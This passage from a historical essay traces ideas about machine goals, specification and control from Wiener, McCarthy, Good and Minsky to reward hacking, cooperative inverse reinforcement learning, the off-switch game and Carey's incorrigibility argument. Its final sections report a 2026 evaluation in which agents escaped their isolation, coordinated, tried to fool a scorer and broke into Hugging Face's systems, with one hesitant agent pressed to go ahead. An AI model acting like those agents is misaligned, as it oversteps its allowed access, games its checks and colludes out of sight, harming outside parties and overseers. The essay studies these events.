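McCarthy was more definite about the motives that robots should lack. He thought any intelligent being would need much the same intellectual structure as a person, because it would face similar problems, but that human motives had many accidental features we would not want to copy. He returned to this in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995). Some researchers had argued that sufficiently intelligent robots would have emotions automatically. McCarthy replied, in a passage that Technosexualities' *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reprints, that building human-like emotions would take a special effort. A programmer could imitate panic by storing a number for the level of fear and letting it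 determine which ideas come into the robot's consciousness. He advised against this, and wanted the reaction to a danger to be one of the robot's goals, which the robot could weigh against the others. Simon, by contrast, had identified emotion with the interrupts that let an animal drop everything for an emergency, a design that might serve a robot better when it has no time to deliberate.

McCarthy wrote that people learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, and that these ideas can become independent of the larger goal behind them. One of his rules for robots was that no subgoal should override the larger goal it serves. This rule would prevent the drift in values that Minsky had noted in 1960, but McCarthy did not say how to implement it.

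The rule protects the top-level goal whether it is good or bad, so a robot that obeys the rule will pursue a bad goal more faithfully. McCarthy's own example suggests another difficulty. A child may learn honesty to please her parents and stay honest after they die. Most people would say she has a conscience, even though she has kept a subgoal after losing the goal that produced it.

McCarthy also wanted people not to take robots for persons. He thought that children would start treating robots as people if the robots looked sad or bored, and that human society was complicated enough already. In his later short story *The Robot and the Baby*, the law requires household robots to follow this "not-a-person principle". A robot tells an alcoholic mother that her baby may die without human love, and she angrily tells it to love the baby itself. The robot then faces a specification problem, because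 it has to work out what to do with words she never meant as an order.

### Simon on purpose and design

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon made purpose central to a general theory. He described an artificial thing as a meeting point between its inner workings and its surroundings, and explained purpose as a relation between those two and a goal. A sundial, for example, tells the time well in a sunny place but not at all in an Arctic winter. This account would apply to a thermostat or a torpedo as well as a chess program, and cyberneticists would have found little to dispute in it.

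Simon's chapter on design uses the problem of choosing the cheapest adequate diet. The designer can vary the quantity of each food, prices and nutritional contents are facts about the world, and the objective is to minimize cost. The constraints limit calories, require enough vitamins, and forbid rutabaga more than once a week. The rutabaga limit has nothing to do with nutrition or money. A designer who forgot it might get a cheap, healthy diet consisting largely of rutabaga, even if the calculation was correct. Simon knew that the answer depends on such details, but he treated them as part of stating the problem, before the mathematics begins.

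In the 1981 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon added a chapter on social planning that came much closer to Wiener's view, stated in 1964, that purposes go out of date. He asked who a planner's client is. He also doubted that planners can fix their final goals in advance, because people discover new goals as they act, and he recommended leaving later generations with choices. But Simon was writing about cities and institutions, and he did not apply the argument to a machine that keeps pursuing its builders' goals after they have changed their minds.

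### Warnings from Good and Minsky

The most explicit warning after Wiener's came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War. He belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club for British cyberneticists whose members included Ashby and MacKay. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

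The argument depends on how quickly the difficulty of design increases. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each later machine needs half as long as the one before, ten rounds take just under two years. If each needs twice as long, because improvements become harder to find, ten rounds take 1,023 years. Good's definition guarantees that the first machine is a better designer than any person, but it does not determine how long each later design will take.

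Good's remark about docility leaves the control question open. People would learn from the machine how to control it, but they could rely on its advice only if it was already docile. Good spent most of the paper on how one might build the machine, using a theory of groups of nerve cells that he adapted from Hebb. He thought it curious that people so seldom made his point about control outside science fiction, which suggests that by 1965 Wiener's articles had not made the subject a common one among scientists.

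Good's background gives the claim about the split some support, because he had ties to cybernetics and preferred networks to symbols. But Minsky, who had given up neural networks in 1956, later issued a warning just as strong. Vernor Vinge's *True Names* is a story about people who meet in an imaginary world inside a computer network, and Minsky wrote an afterword for an edition of 1984. He argued that it is always dangerous to hand over a wish without understanding how somebody will carry it out. The more freedom a servant has to choose the means, the more likely we are to find out too late that it misunderstood the goal. His examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", the story that Wiener had used in *God and Golem, Inc.*

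Minsky thought the greatest risk would come when people built programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful. People would be tempted to build such programs partly to avoid the effort of working out what they wanted. He suggested that if a genie offered three wishes, the sensible first wish would be to learn what one wants most.

Minsky set aside the control of machines in his 1960 survey, but by 1984 he had stated both the specification question and the control question as clearly as Wiener had. His attachment to symbolic AI had not kept him from seeing them. He stated them in an afterword to a work of science fiction, the genre in which Good had said such ideas usually appeared, so a graduate student who read only the journals could have missed them.

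### What critics and researchers argued about

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, who led MIT's AI laboratory with Minsky, included a section ironically titled "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". The section is about chess rather than Wiener's warnings. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had accused Wiener of boasting on behalf of AI by saying that chess programs played textbook moves up to some point in the middle game. Papert pointed out that Wiener had said in his next sentence that the programs commit absurdities when they go wrong. He added that the incident was unimportant because Wiener was "not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". Papert was thus defending Wiener's accuracy while treating him as an outsider to AI, twelve years after Dartmouth.

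Papert expected robots like those in Isaac Asimov's stories to bring "grave social and psychological problems", and he sympathized with people who feared for their society and culture. He would have liked to write an essay about how to fit people and machines into one coherent way of thinking. He wrote about Dreyfus instead, because Dreyfus's papers were influential and Papert thought their arguments incompetent. This suggests another reason for the silence about goals, unrelated to symbols. Critics kept telling AI researchers that their machines would never work, and the researchers spent their time answering that claim.

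One of Papert's replies touches on the control question. He imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers could easily describe its rule roughly, but they might never understand exactly how it decides which cubes go on the left. He used the example to argue that failing to find the rule for a human skill does not prove that no program could have that skill. Papert saw no cause for alarm in the sealed computer, and there is none when it sorts only cubes. The same example would have supported Wiener if the computer had been sorting patients or prisoners.

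Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, did find it alarming. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how seriously some people took it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* quoted Wiener's warning that people may understand a fast machine too late. He argued that many large programs were already beyond anyone's understanding because so many programmers had patched them over the years. McCarthy hoped to repair programs of this kind by asking what they believed. Weizenbaum also held that people should not leave some decisions to computers, even if computers can make them. McCarthy reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". Leading AI researchers had now met Wiener's argument in a colleague's work.

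### Whether the machines were too weak for the question to matter

Perhaps researchers said little about machines' goals because their machines could do so little. McCarthy's assessments from the period support this. In 1972 he wrote that existing systems behaved properly only in very limited circumstances. A year later the British government's main funder of university science published a harsh report on AI by the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill. In his response, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy defended the field but called it "only moderately successful" so far. Chess programs had reached the level of an experienced amateur, and McCarthy lost a £250 bet that they would do better by 1978.

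The same review helps to explain where the dangerous machines were. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy agreed that nobody would use AI methods for them, because radio signals give the airplane's exact position and the runway is straight and clear. AI would be necessary for landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes, and it was not nearly ready. In 1973, therefore, the machines that held passengers' lives in the balance belonged to control engineers. (McCarthy also wrote that control theory had "turned out to have little relevance to AI", which is the complaint about method that he later gave as a reason for avoiding the word "cybernetics".)

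But weakness explains the researchers' programs better than it explains their opinions. Nor do expectations of machine power alone explain how much Simon, McCarthy and Good worried. Simon predicted in 1957 that a program would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty, yet he was among the calmest of the founders. McCarthy thought progress only moderate, but he put the conquest of the world on his list of problems. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the century and did worry about its docility. Three people are too few to settle whether researchers who expected more powerful machines generally worried more.

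A machine does not have to be intelligent to do harm. Time's *The Mind in the Machine*, an essay on the public's fear that computers would take command, begins with a factory robot that had crushed a man to death in Japan the year before. Industrial robots of the time mostly repeated programmed movements and were far less capable than Shakey in every respect except strength. Safety depends on how much a machine controls and whether it can detect that something is wrong, and a simple machine can be dangerous in both respects.

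The weakness of the machines is most convincing as an explanation for the lack of technical research on machine goals. McCarthy said in 1972 that it was easy to connect a television camera to a computer, but very hard to program the computer "to find the people in the picture". A programmer who wanted to forbid a robot from running into people would have had to start with that problem, because the robot could not tell that anyone was there.

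## The return of objectives and control, 1985–2026

### Robots with goals but no list of goals

Brooks (1991) wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Shakey and the other early mobile robots "operated excruciatingly slowly" because they spent most of their computing on perceiving the world and building a model of it. The planner then worked inside the model, and Shakey's feedback from the world came late. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved one of Shakey's blocks, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and the robot detected the change only if it affected the current task.

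From the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT's AI laboratory, built robots without a central model. Simple circuits connected their sensors closely to their motors. In one early design, the first layer of circuits kept the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. If somebody stepped in front of the robot, the first layer turned it aside immediately, and there was no plan to revise. This design is closer to Holt's imaginary water creature of 1915 than to the General Problem Solver.

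Brooks held that an observer can "legitimately talk about an agent's beliefs and goals" even if the agent handles no symbols while it runs. The 1943 paper on purpose had said nearly the same about torpedoes, and McCarthy had said it about thermostats. But a programmer could print out the General Problem Solver's goals, while a robot with its goals built into its circuits has no such list, so anyone who wants to know what it is trying to do has to watch it. This makes the control question harder. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks reported that such robots had come to use plans and goals as well, though not in the traditional way.

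He also explained the split without referring to goals, by arguing that researchers' computers shape their theories of thought. AI's founders had machines with one fast processor and a large passive memory, which suited search. Cyberneticists had what Brooks called "very different tools", and their theories had matching limits. For example, Wiener described how a machine could choose a chess move by considering the opponent's best replies, but he restricted the idea to two or three moves, presumably for practical reasons. Brooks's explanation fits Ashby, who built with magnets and switches, but not Rochester, who used IBM's digital machines to simulate nerve nets.

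In the same paper, Brooks observed that the founders of a research program know its assumptions, but people who join later lose sight of them. He meant technical and philosophical assumptions in general, but something similar may have happened with goals. McCarthy had listed robots' purposes as an unsolved problem, while a student who learned planning from STRIPS learned only that a person enters the goal.

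### Rewards, returns and the agent textbook

Other researchers made the objective part of the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, which took shape as a field in the 1980s, the *agent* is whatever chooses the actions. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. Its *return* is the sum of its later rewards, with more distant ones counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. The agent has to find the way of acting with the highest expected return.

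The best return available from a state *s* satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × *V*(*s*′) ],

where *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the state that the action leads to. Control engineers had used this equation since the 1950s, when the mathematician Richard Bellman developed it. They usually write it with costs and look for the minimum, but a cost is just a reward with a minus sign. If the reward in the heated room is minus the square of the temperature gap, the agent with the best return is a good temperature regulator. Reinforcement learning mainly adds ways to estimate *V* by trial and error when nobody knows in advance what the actions will do. It also eases the credit problem that had troubled Minsky, since the agent can credit a move for leading to a better state without waiting for the end of the game.

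In 1995 Russell and Norvig organized their textbook around agents, defining AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. A rational agent does whatever it expects to maximize its *performance measure*, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This definition covers a theorem prover, a checkers program and a thermostat, so students now learned to include an objective when describing any AI system. But the designer still supplied the performance measure, as Ashby had supplied the limits of the Homeostat.

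The 2010 edition gives an example of a sensible measure going wrong, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells. A vacuum robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of dirt it cleans up, and the floor has three pieces. If it cleans one piece per step and then stops, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. If instead of stopping it keeps dumping a piece back onto the floor and cleaning it up again, forever, its return is about 6.16. Under the equation, dumping dirt is therefore the better policy. A designer could reward the robot for each moment the floor is clean, which removes the reason to dump dirt but gives the robot a reason to keep people out of the room.

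### Wiener's sentence in a technical paper

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) opens with Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose put into a machine and uses it to introduce a formal problem. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their two co-authors call the warning one of the earliest explanations of what happens when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective.

Letting a machine infer its objective is one way to avoid specifying the wrong one. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes a person's behavior and infers the rewards that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method to align a robot with a person. A robot that observes someone making coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, although people teach better when they explain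 things and exaggerate.

They therefore described the situation as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows what the reward depends on, and the robot has to find out. In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, and the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more. The 92 staples are worth 46.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that recognizes she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, and the total rises to 51.

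Computing such solutions is hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modified the Bellman equation to take advantage of the human's full knowledge of the reward, and could then solve larger games. In those games too, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

However, watching someone may not be enough to learn what she wants, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves for a simple case. Suppose a woman who wants coffee always goes to the kitchen, while one who wants any drink goes to the kitchen half the time and to the water cooler otherwise. A robot that initially considers the two goals equally likely and sees her go to the kitchen can become only two-thirds confident that she wants coffee, even if it knows that she acts perfectly. The 1943 paper's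 theory of purpose had the same difficulty with the car that follows a man. Cooperative games let the human act more informatively.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) made the argument for general readers. He called the approach of his own textbook the "standard model" and rejected it. He argued that machines should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat people's behavior as the evidence for them. Designers in both cybernetics and symbolic AI had always specified the top-level goal, and Russell proposed leaving it partly open.

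### Why an uncertain machine would accept an off switch

Turing suggested in 1951 that people might stay in charge of thinking machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a machine would let them. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it once it is off, so staying on becomes a subgoal, even if the robot has no will or desire to survive. This subgoal, which Samuel would have called a derived intention, gives the robot a reason to disable its off switch.

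In the game, the robot has a plan that may be good or bad for a human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Suppose a greenhouse robot plans to raise the temperature to 30 degrees overnight. It estimates a 70 percent chance that this is worth 10 to the grower and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −15.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (70%) | If the plan is bad (30%) | Average |
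|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because the grower knows which case is real and will press the switch only in the bad one. It beats acting at once by 4.5, which is the 30 percent chance of harm times the loss of 15. The robot has to treat the switch as information about her wishes. If it thought she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.25, and it would act at once instead. Shakey could not use human intervention as information in this way, since it could not tell a janitor's correction from a slip of its wheels.

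Whether the robot should wait for the human depends on how sure it is of its plan and how often the human errs. The paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake, but the figures here use a constant error rate for simplicity. In the greenhouse, waiting is better than acting at once if the grower is right at least 61 percent of the time. If the robot is 98 percent sure that its plan is good, she has to be right more than 97 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that a robot was sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

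The main objection came a year later, when Carey (2017) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot defers because it has correctly described what it is uncertain about. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or minus 50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases and more than the human can ever gain.

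A switch that the robot can ignore does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that being off is worth 0. If a programmer instead forces the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from nine robots in ten and 0 from the tenth, or 0.9 on average. This works only if the robot cannot avoid the switch, and a faulty robot expects to benefit from avoiding it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes a sound robot shut down too.

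A defender can reply that the robot should also be uncertain about the sign, and about anything else a programmer might get wrong. Carey answered that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with all possible worlds and values. He also discussed a remedy from Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys at first and checks whether its theory of the human predicts her orders. This check helps only with errors it can detect. Carey preferred to rely on one small module that programmers can verify, such as a working shutdown button.

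The objection limits what the greenhouse calculation can guarantee, but does not refute it. Wiener had treated a correct purpose and the ability to interfere as two separate protections. In the off-switch game, the ability to interfere depends on what the robot believes about its purpose, so one mistake in the specification can remove both. A robot might reasonably have both uncertainty about its purpose, for ordinary cases, and a forced shutdown, for mistakes in the program. Other researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Carey's result in explaining the term.

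The reasons these researchers gave for their work may help explain why concern had been low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the off switch matters because AI systems are becoming more capable. They also criticized the assumption that an agent knows its reward, which is as common in work on learning agents as in work on agents that plan with symbols. Reinforcement learning gave the field a precise way to state objectives in the 1980s, well before this worry became a common research topic.

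### How much of Wiener's agenda won

Michael Jordan wrote in 2018 that Wiener's agenda had come to dominate under McCarthy's label, which makes the return of objectives and control look complete. Jordan associated McCarthy's agenda with logic, and he expected the dominance of Wiener's to be temporary. Language models are a good test of his view because they became the field's main technology after he wrote this.

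Neural networks are trained by a form of feedback. A network starts with poor weights, compares its output with a target, and changes each weight to reduce the error. If the best value of one weight *w* is 3 and the error is (*w* − 3)², the slope of the error is 2 × (*w* − 3). Subtracting *k* times the slope from *w* multiplies the gap between *w* and 3 by (1 − 2*k*). With *k* = 0.25 the gap halves each time, and with *k* above 1 it grows. Programmers call *k* the learning rate, and it does the same job as the gain in a thermostat or a torpedo. *What's in a Name?*, an opinion essay in Sublation Magazine, concludes that "cybernetics" would be a better name than "AI", since the networks are little more than "a kind of thermostat on steroids". The comparison fits training, but most language models' weights stay fixed when people use them.

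A language-model agent also runs in a loop. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the text that the model reads before it writes the next command. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe the text as the state of the system, the model as the regulator and the results as the feedback. They argue that cybernetics is the theory such agents need, and they list where the agents fall short of it:

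- **Feedback.** Agents have the loop, but they often repeat an earlier plan without taking the latest result into account. Programs around the model, called harnesses, now make it respond to each result before continuing.
- **Stability of the goal.** As error messages and partial results pile up, the original instruction loses its influence, and the agent drifts toward some other goal.
- **Variety.** Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances. A greenhouse with three kinds of weather needs at least three heater settings to stay at one temperature. More tools and a richer memory help an agent here, but nobody can count the situations it might meet on the internet, so the law warns of a shortage without measuring it.
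- **Regulation of its own reasoning.** An agent should notice that it is going in circles, which no result from outside may ever tell it.

To handle drifting goals, Wang and colleagues propose a fast loop that keeps the agent on its goal and a slow loop that revises the goal, perhaps by asking a person, when the agent persistently fails. They credit the idea to Ashby, but his Homeostat never changed its limits. A machine that changes its own limits is closer to what Canguilhem thought cybernetics lacked. It also brings back the specification question, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good revision.

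Today's agents lack, above all, the theory that made feedback useful to engineers. The designer of a torpedo could calculate which gains would make the torpedo settle on its target, but nobody can do the same for a language-model agent. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, without the formal methods common in control theory. According to *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025), most learning theory still takes a static view, though ideas about stability and feedback have revived a little.

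These systems also have features of McCarthy's symbolic AI. Language models work on discrete tokens, and agents built on them write programs, state subgoals and search for solutions in words. The subgoals are often as easy to read as those of the General Problem Solver, although they do not always show why the model acted. Jordan was right about how researchers build the models, but the agents do much of their work by methods resembling Newell and Simon's.

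Whether any of this work descends from cybernetics is a separate question. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls Wiener's program largely the true predecessor of today's work on "embodied intelligence" and states that it inspired McCulloch and Pitts in 1943. *When control meets large language models* (2026) reverses the influence, saying that Wiener recognized the importance of their neuron model and invited them to work with him. The second account fits the dates better, since *Cybernetics* appeared five years after their paper. But it also describes cybernetics and AI as closely intertwined in the 1960s, when, by Newell's dating, they were separating.

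These are technical works with short historical introductions. The historian Ronald Kline placed the end of American cybernetics in 1975, which would make today's resemblance a revival or a rediscovery. Wang and colleagues write that engineers arrived at feedback loops for agents by trial and error, which gives some support to rediscovery. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* quotes a harsher account of the break from Peter Cariani, who wrote in 2010 that by the mid-1960s the proponents of symbolic AI controlled the funding and "ruthlessly defunded" cybernetics. But von Foerster's laboratory was still well funded in 1968.

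### A test that agents tried to pass the wrong way

Systems that score well on a measure without achieving its intended purpose have become common enough that the problem has a name, *reward hacking*. In a well-known example from about a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. The failure was harmless and easy to see on the screen, as a bad strategy in checkers would be.

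In July 2026 the same fault had effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal evaluation of how well several models could attack software. Each task required an agent to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

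The most detailed account of their reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce a flag without breaking into the program. But they had read a description of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained flags, so these efforts did not raise their scores.

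A flag was supposed to show skill at breaking into software, but the agents could produce one without that skill. Wiener's partial test for translation had the same weakness. His warning also applied to machines that people cannot correct in time, and the evidence on that point is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face took a few days, but the behavior behind it had been visible for much longer. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent left its first note for other agents on May 12. A team at the company saw unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on July 19.

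Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The delay resembles the bottle factory more than the missile, because the information existed but did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI has since promised more monitoring and safeguards that work as fast as the agents do, which also addresses the faster kind of failure.

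The evidence is limited because METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says the report notes any important removal. The agents under investigation were working for a score on either company's account, but OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of their behavior, while METR stresses curiosity about the scorer over theft of answers.

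### Whether the intentions were still the programmer's

Part of the July incident fits Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are either its programmer's or derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Someone at OpenAI gave the agents a test to pass, and learning how the scorer worked was a step toward passing it. Nothing described in either report requires the agents to have had the kind of will that Samuel said machines lack.

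But nobody wrote the rules by which the agents derived that step, as a programmer had for the General Problem Solver. A language model acquires its habits in training. OpenAI found that in one training run the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messages began with models that had learned to cooperate in tasks where cooperation was allowed. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) calls this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system misapplies what it learned to situations outside its training, and contrasts it with the explicitly defined goals of early expert systems.

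"The programmer's intentions" now covers at least three things that can differ: what the developers wanted, what the reward or scorer measured, and what the trained system tends to pursue. The developers wanted a fair measure of skill, but what the agents pursued in July included passing a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. Wiener worried about the gap between the first two. His bottle factory does exactly what its instructions say, whereas the agents did not follow theirs.

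*Misaligned by Design* (2025) makes a related point about much simpler systems that sort cases into classes. It quotes Wiener's sentence and questions whether putting the right purpose into a machine is enough, since a correct and precisely stated purpose can still be a poor thing to train on. Suppose that missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A programmer can build that ratio into the training. This encourages the right kind of answer, but it may also make the machine learn less about how to recognize the disease.

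Some agents in the incident took goals from one another. They left their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group, and one that had hesitated over an unauthorized action received a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. These goals came from neither the programmer nor the person who set the task. The agents also had evidence of what people wanted. METR found that agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their assignments and joined the attack anyway. That recognition would have given an uncertain robot of Russell's kind a reason to stop and ask.

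Samuel's argument about responsibility holds up better than his argument about intentions. OpenAI chose the rewards, ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards and set tasks that had no solution. It describes the resulting dangerous actions as ones "that no human directed", which is true but does not make the company less responsible for them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

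Nobody has yet shown exactly how training produced the behavior. OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing "may have contributed". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether such behavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Samuel could answer the equivalent question about his checkers program by reading its weights and the rule that changed them.
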